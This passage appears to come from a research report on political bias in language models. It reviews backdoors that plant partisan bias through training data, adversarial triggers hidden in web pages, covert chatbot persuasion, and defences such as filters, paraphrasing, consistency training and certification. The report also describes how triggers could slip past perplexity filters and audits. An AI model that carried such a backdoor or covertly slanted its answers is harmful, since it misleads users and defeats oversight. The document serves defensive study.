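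Web authors have the most to gain from a trigger, but they are the least able to make one work. The trigger would have to work from the middle of a long document, surrounded by text that wasn't used in the search for it. The author usually doesn't know which model will read the page, and Meade and colleagues found that triggers for harmful replies often fail on other models. The chatbot also has to retrieve that page. An author who can get a chatbot to read a page could instead fill it with slanted arguments, which need no search and don't depend on a particular model.

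### An attacker who controls the training

Someone who trains a model can plant a bias in it rather than rely on an existing weakness. Das, Chantasantitam and colleagues (2026), in *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models*, studied a model builder who does this and then distributes the model through a site such as Hugging Face. In more than 1,000 evaluations, mostly on Llama 2 7B Chat, they tried to make answers about abortion, Joe Biden or the company OpenAI more positive or more negative.

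Some of their backdoors respond to particular words, while others respond to any question about Biden. GPT-5-nano rated the negativity of the answers from 0 to 1, and the untampered model scored 0.13. The table shows the average ratings for backdoors meant to make answers more negative. Where it gives two figures, one is for training answers that contained only slanted text, and the other is for training answers that added slanted text to an ordinary answer.

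| Method | What sets off the bias | Average negativity |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Composite backdoor attack | Several chosen words together | 0.17–0.21 |
| EmbedX | Words with altered embeddings | 0.21–0.22 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | The subject | 0.21 |
| Preference optimisation | The subject | 0.26–0.29 |
| Virtual prompt injection | The subject | 0.37–0.48 |

In virtual prompt injection, the attacker asks a stronger model to answer questions under an instruction such as "describe Biden negatively", then trains the target model on the questions and slanted answers without the instruction. When slanted examples made up only 5% of the training data, negativity about Biden reached 0.45, about the same as when they made up all of it (0.44).

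Most of the tampered models scored within 0.05 of the original's 0.46 on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, so a buyer who checked only general ability would notice little. Positive bias was much harder to plant, and the best attempt lowered negativity only from 0.13 to 0.10. The original answers were already positive, which left little room to make them more so. Before any tampering, the model also assigned higher probability to the negative training texts than to the positive ones.

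Das and colleagues planted attitudes toward a subject, but an attacker could adapt their method to make a model treat users differently by party. That backdoor would need no unusual string, and an auditor could find it by comparing the model's answers to users who signal different parties. If the backdoor also required a rare word, the difference between those answers would look normal on prompts without the word.

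CROW, one of two methods tested for removing the planted bias, fine-tunes the suspect model so that its internal activity changes more consistently from layer to layer. It weakened many of the backdoors but left virtual prompt injection largely effective, and it substantially lowered the models' MMLU scores. For some positive backdoors, it made the answers more negative than the original model's.

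CleanGen compares the suspect model's token probabilities with those of a clean reference model and replaces tokens that are unusually likely under the suspect model. This brought the answers closer to normal with little loss of ability, but it requires keeping two models in memory and doubles the computational overhead. CleanGen would probably not help against a trigger found by search if the reference were a clean copy of the same model, because the copy would have the same weakness. A reference model from another developer might not respond to the trigger, but the two models would also differ on ordinary prompts, so CleanGen would replace some harmless tokens.

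### How much harm a trigger could do

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested how covert persuasion by a chatbot affects people. They built a chatbot and had registered voters in three US states use it for four weeks. They then randomly assigned 3,160 of these voters to one of three groups for another eight weeks. One group's chatbot had a system prompt telling it to argue against the user's view of universal basic income whenever the subject would come up naturally. The other two groups used an unmodified chatbot, and one of them also had a single openly persuasive conversation at the end.

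Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, and a single open conversation moved it by 0.36. The researchers also treated one survey question about a payment of $1,500 a month as a vote. Covert argument shifted the vote by 1 percentage point (95% confidence interval -1.6 to 3.7), and the open conversation shifted it by 21 points (17 to 25).

This was partly because the subject seldom came up. The chatbot mentioned basic income in about 3.4% of the first group's conversations, and 40% of the participants never saw it do so, even after the researchers added features to encourage talk about the economy. Rarity doesn't explain everything, though, because the estimated effect on people who did receive the argument was still only 0.068 standard deviations. The covert passages that named the policy had a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the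 open condition.

A trigger would work somewhat differently, because it would act after the user had already raised a political subject. A smaller test in the same study is closer to this situation. The researchers paid participants to discuss social media with a chatbot that either presented it favourably or gave a balanced account. The favourable version moved opinion by 0.168 standard deviations, of which 0.101 remained three weeks later.

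Other experiments have found that conversations with language models can change political views. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (Phan, Kim and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of 935 voters in which brief conversations reduced stated support for Donald Trump among about 20% of his supporters. An earlier experiment, reported in *Biased AI Can Influence Political Decision-Making* (Fisher, Feng and others), found that politically biased models can affect people's decisions as well as their opinions.

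None of these figures directly measures the harm from amplification. Velez and colleagues had their chatbot argue against what people believed, whereas a model with a wider cue gap gives partisans more of what they already believe. That might harden their opinions or leave them less informed about the other side, but it is a poor way to win converts, so a propagandist seeking votes would do better with a stance shift.

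The number of people a trigger could reach also matters. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reports that about 5.75% of US conversations on its consumer app touched on politics, public policy or social issues during one week in September. About 0.51% concerned elections or voting, and in 0.01% users asked whom or what to vote for. Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) reports that by Election Day, about 10% of conversations touched on politics and more than 5% concerned elections or voting.

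If a trigger on a web page affected one in 100 conversations about elections on Election Day, and each of those conversations had the full 21-point effect of open persuasion, the average shift over all conversations would be about 0.01 percentage points. The effect could be larger in a particular local contest. Anthropic found that people were much more likely to ask for help deciding how to vote in judicial races and on ballot measures, where a chatbot may read only a few pages.

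Covert influence may also be discovered. Participants whose chatbot argued covertly rated it slightly more biased and were less willing to recommend it. Velez and colleagues argue that independent audits could catch covert persuasion because it has to appear in the chatbot's answers. Their argument is good for a changed system prompt, but auditors who send clean prompts would never encounter a trigger hidden on a web page.

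### Filtering improbable text

The simplest defence against nonsensical triggers is to reject prompts that contain nonsense. A filter uses a language model to calculate the prompt's perplexity, which is $e$ raised to the average negative log-probability of its tokens. Suppose 40 ordinary tokens have an average negative log-probability of 3, which gives a perplexity of about 20. Adding six trigger tokens that average 10 raises the perplexity to about 50, which a filter could easily detect.

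The same trigger raises the perplexity of a web page of 1,000 ordinary tokens only from 20 to 21. The filter therefore has to examine short stretches of text or individual tokens. Das and colleagues mention one such method, ONION, which looks for tokens that are outliers in perplexity.

Checking short stretches produces more false alarms, because names, computer code and typing errors are improbable too. If a filter wrongly flags one prompt in 1,000 and only one in a million contains a trigger, it flags about 1,000 harmless prompts for every real trigger. Deleting the suspicious tokens is less disruptive than rejecting the prompt, but it can remove a candidate's name or part of a quotation.

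Fluent triggers are harder to filter out. An attacker who knows the filter's threshold can discard every candidate above it during the search. This leaves fewer triggers to choose from and may weaken the result, but nobody appears to have measured how much of the effect on a political cue gap would remain.

### Paraphrasing the input

Another model can paraphrase the prompt before it reaches the chatbot. This will probably break a trigger that depends on exact tokens, even one fluent enough to pass a filter. The defence also doesn't require a list of known triggers.

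Paraphrasing prompts may fail as a defense if the trigger is a garbled instruction, because the paraphrasing model might turn it into clear English and pass it on. The paraphrasing model should therefore leave out text it can't interpret, although that could also remove legitimate names or technical terms.

Paraphrasing requires an extra model call, and rewriting a long web page can take more computation than answering the question. Paraphrasing can also damage quotations, code and legal wording. A faithful paraphrase keeps a user's statement such as "I am a Republican", so even if paraphrasing stopped every trigger, the gap in answers that ordinary political cues produce would remain. Removing the statement would close that gap but would also remove information the user may want the model to use.

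To test paraphrasing fairly as a defence, an auditor has to search for triggers with the paraphrasing model switched on. A trigger found with it switched off may fail only because nobody selected it to survive paraphrasing.

### Training on triggers that a search has found

Developers can also use the search itself. They find a trigger, add it to matched prompts, and train the model to respond as it did without the trigger. For each question $i$, let $g_i(t)$ be the cue gap with the trigger and $g_i^0$ the original model's gap without it. The training loss could be

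$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \frac{\mu}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[g_i(t)-g_i^0\big]^2$$

where $L_{\text{task}}$ preserves the model's other abilities and $\mu$ sets the weight of the penalty. This penalises amplification without requiring the model to ignore the user's politics altogether. A developer who considers the original gap too large can replace $g_i^0$ with zero.

Guo and colleagues' training against gender and racial bias worked in a similar way. Of the methods discussed here for reducing bias in an untampered model, theirs is the only one built around strings found by searching for a difference between groups. They did not test political cues or a modern chat model.

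Removing one trigger may leave others that work equally well, so the developer has to search for new triggers after each round of training and test the model on them. With the settings estimated earlier, one GCG search takes about 10 million runs of the model, so ten rounds take about 100 million, not counting the training. A weak search could also miss the remaining triggers and lead the developer to think there are none.

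### Political consistency training

Phan and colleagues trained a model to treat opposing political topics alike. They wanted to reduce what they call "covert political bias", in which a model can favour one side through its framing or effort without stating an opinion. For example, when they asked GPT-5.5 to criticise Christianity, it wrote a long critique, but when they asked about Islam, it declined to make what it called a blanket attack and offered a more qualified critique.

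Their test uses 50 pairs of topics, such as socialism and capitalism or Barack Obama and Ronald Reagan. The model argues for and against each topic in a pair. One judge scores "sentiment consistency" by comparing the two answers for differences in rhetoric, using a list of 38 techniques such as cherry-picking. Another judge scores "helpfulness consistency" by rating how helpful each answer is.

Either score alone would be easy to game. A model that hedges on everything can have consistent sentiment, and one that enthusiastically adopts any position can be consistently helpful. Phan and colleagues therefore used reinforcement learning with prompts for both goals. On the sentiment prompts, the reward for an answer $y$ is

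$$r(y) = r_{\text{bias}}(y)\times r_{\text{help}}(y)$$

The bias term is highest when a judge places the answer midway between a left-leaning and a right-leaning example. The other term is zero for broken answers and small for answers that avoid taking a position, so balanced but useless answers can't score high.

They trained Qwen3-14B on about 1,000 prompts and used a different judge for the final evaluation. The last column of the table shows results from a separate test based on Anthropic's public set of paired political requests.

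| Model | Sentiment consistency | Helpfulness consistency | Even-handedness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-14B before training | 20.9% | 51.6% | 82% |
| Qwen3-14B after training | 61.5% | 95.1% | 98% |
| GPT-5.5 | 38.0% | 76.3% | 90% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40.5% | 72.8% | 91% |

The trained model beat every leading model in the comparison. Some of the gain in sentiment consistency may come from learning the judges' list of techniques, since training and evaluation used the same list. The improvement on Anthropic's requests is better evidence that the training generalises, since those prompts look quite different. A system prompt containing Anthropic's public instructions on even-handedness was less effective. It raised sentiment consistency in Claude models but lowered helpfulness consistency by about as much.

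The method doesn't directly target the cue gap, because its pairs vary the topic but not the user. A model could describe Obama and Reagan with equal warmth and still tell Republicans and Democrats different things about taxes. Phan and colleagues acknowledge that a political opinion the user mentioned earlier in a conversation could cause inconsistencies that their single-turn tests miss.

They suggest adapting the training to sycophancy by using one example that agrees with the user and another that contradicts the user, so that an answer midway between the two would earn the highest reward. This is probably the most promising version for countering amplification, but it would need testing with both political cues and searched triggers, because the published experiments use ordinary prompts.

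### Reasoning prompts, self-correction and preference optimisation

*Inference-Time Mitigation* tested three defences against openly biased instructions. Five open models summarised transcripts of 100 C-SPAN videos, and a larger model, Qwen3-32B, rated the summaries from 1 (extremely biased) to 5 (unbiased).

Before the model writes the summary, the reasoning prompt tells it to identify the policy, list the arguments on both sides, plan a neutral opening and state that it will stay neutral. For preference optimisation, the researchers trained the models on pairs of preferred and rejected summaries. For self-correction, the model writes a summary, reviews it for bias and rewrites it using the review and the transcript.

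The table gives averages across the five models, calculated from their individual scores.

| Prompt | Defence | Neutrality score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Neutral | None | 4.24 |
| Biased | None | 1.72 |
| Biased | Reasoning prompt | 4.16 |
| Biased | Preference optimisation | 3.98 |
| Jailbreak | Self-correction | 2.47 in the first draft, 4.49 in the last |
| Jailbreak | Self-correction and reasoning prompt | 3.47 in the first draft, 4.56 in the last |

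The paper's text gives 2.14 for biased prompts without a defence, but the five scores in its results average 1.72. On these figures, the reasoning prompt recovered about 97% of the lost neutrality and preference optimisation about 90%. Some individual results were weaker than these averages. With the reasoning prompt, Ministral 3 14B reached 3.20, compared with 3.85 on neutral prompts. Preference optimisation brought Qwen3.5 9B back to 3.08, compared with 4.47 on neutral prompts.

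One judge model produced all these scores, and the researchers left evaluation by human experts for future work. The computation each defence needs is easier to compare. A reasoning prompt makes each answer longer, and self-correction requires three rounds of writing. Preference optimisation requires training but adds little computation when the model answers.

The researchers wrote all the biased prompts by hand, so the results don't show how well any of these methods would work against a trigger found by automated search. The bias was also easy for the reviewing model to detect, because the jailbreak prompt told the summarizing model to call the other side's arguments corrupt and dangerous. The reviewing model could also check the summary against a transcript, but a question about what tax policy should be has no such reference text.

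A reviewer who sees only one answer may be unable to detect a cue gap, meaning a difference between the answers a model gives with and without a political cue. To catch it, the system would have to generate a second answer without the cue and compare the two. That would at least double the computation, and a trigger left in both prompts could still distort the answer without the cue.

### Certification with random prefixes

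Statistical certification puts an upper bound on how often a defence fails. An auditor draws a random string, places it before a matched pair of prompts and checks whether the cue gap exceeds a chosen threshold, such as 0.5. Fairness researchers call such prompts "counterfactual" because they show how the model would have answered a different user.

If the auditor repeats the test $n$ times with independent draws and sees no failures, the failure probability is, with 95% confidence, at most

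$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

This is 5.8% after 50 tests and 0.3% after 1,000. The calculation doesn't require access to the weights or assumptions about how the model works. Each test uses two prompts, so 1,000 tests require 2,000 answers at one answer per prompt.

But the guarantee covers strings drawn at random, while an attacker can search for strings that widen the gap and needs only one. A vocabulary of 49,152 tokens allows about $1.4 \times 10^{28}$ six-token strings. Even if no more than 0.3% of them widen the gap, up to $4 \times 10^{25}$ triggers could remain.

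Auditors can make the test more relevant by sampling altered copies of known triggers, for example with one or two tokens replaced. The certificate then covers only this narrower set of strings, so it can show that a defence works against more than the exact triggers used to build it, but not that it works against triggers found by a new search.

### What developers and the US government test

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) sets the goal that ChatGPT should have no political bias in any direction, while keeping "the user in control". OpenAI's test scores each answer from 0 (objective) to 1 (heavily biased) on five kinds of bias, listed in Windows Central's *OpenAI says GPT‑5 cuts political bias*. One, "user escalation", is mirroring or amplifying the user's stance, which is close to the cue gap. The others are dismissing the user's view, expressing personal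 opinions, covering the sides unevenly and refusing without good reason.

GPT-5 showed 30% less bias than earlier models, according to Axios' *OpenAI says GPT-5 is its least biased model yet* (2025). It remained nearly objective on neutral or slightly slanted prompts but showed moderate bias on emotionally charged ones, which used ordinary wording rather than tokens chosen by a search.

Anthropic's test compares a model's answers to opposing requests, such as arguments for Democratic and Republican healthcare policies. The 2025 version has 1,350 pairs of requests covering 150 topics and nine kinds of task. A judge checks whether the model gives both sides similarly detailed and well-supported help, mentions opposing views and avoids refusals. On the main measure, Claude Opus 4.1 scored 95%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 97% and GPT-5 89%. The newer Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 scored 99%, according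 to *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026), an article on the machine-run website The Stochastic Parrot.

A model can score high on this test and still have a large cue gap. A model that writes an equally good essay for each party passes, even if it also tells each user that their own party is right. A trigger that widened the gap equally for both parties might not lower the score. The 2025 test consists of short, ordinary requests with one answer each and includes no triggers found by search.

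US federal agencies must follow the Office of Management and Budget's December 2025 memorandum, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025). Their contracts for language models must require truthful answers to factual questions and "ideological neutrality". Developers may not intentionally build partisan judgements into a model's output unless the user prompts those judgements or can readily see them. The Department of Energy (2026) has issued guidance on applying these principles to its purchases.

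Vendors must provide a usage policy, model documentation, user resources and a way to report violations. Agencies may also ask for system prompts, the results of bias tests with paired prompts, and information about red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model fail. The memorandum doesn't require any of these tests or a search for triggers. Hickok (2026) criticises it for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for weak scrutiny of existing contracts.

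The memorandum's definition is also hard to apply to triggers. A planted backdoor like those in Das and colleagues' study would clearly break the rule if the developer meant to favour a party. A trigger found by search exploits a weakness that nobody intended, so its existence alone would not show that the developer had broken the rule. If a user has said "I am a Republican", a vendor could also argue that the user prompted the partisan answer.
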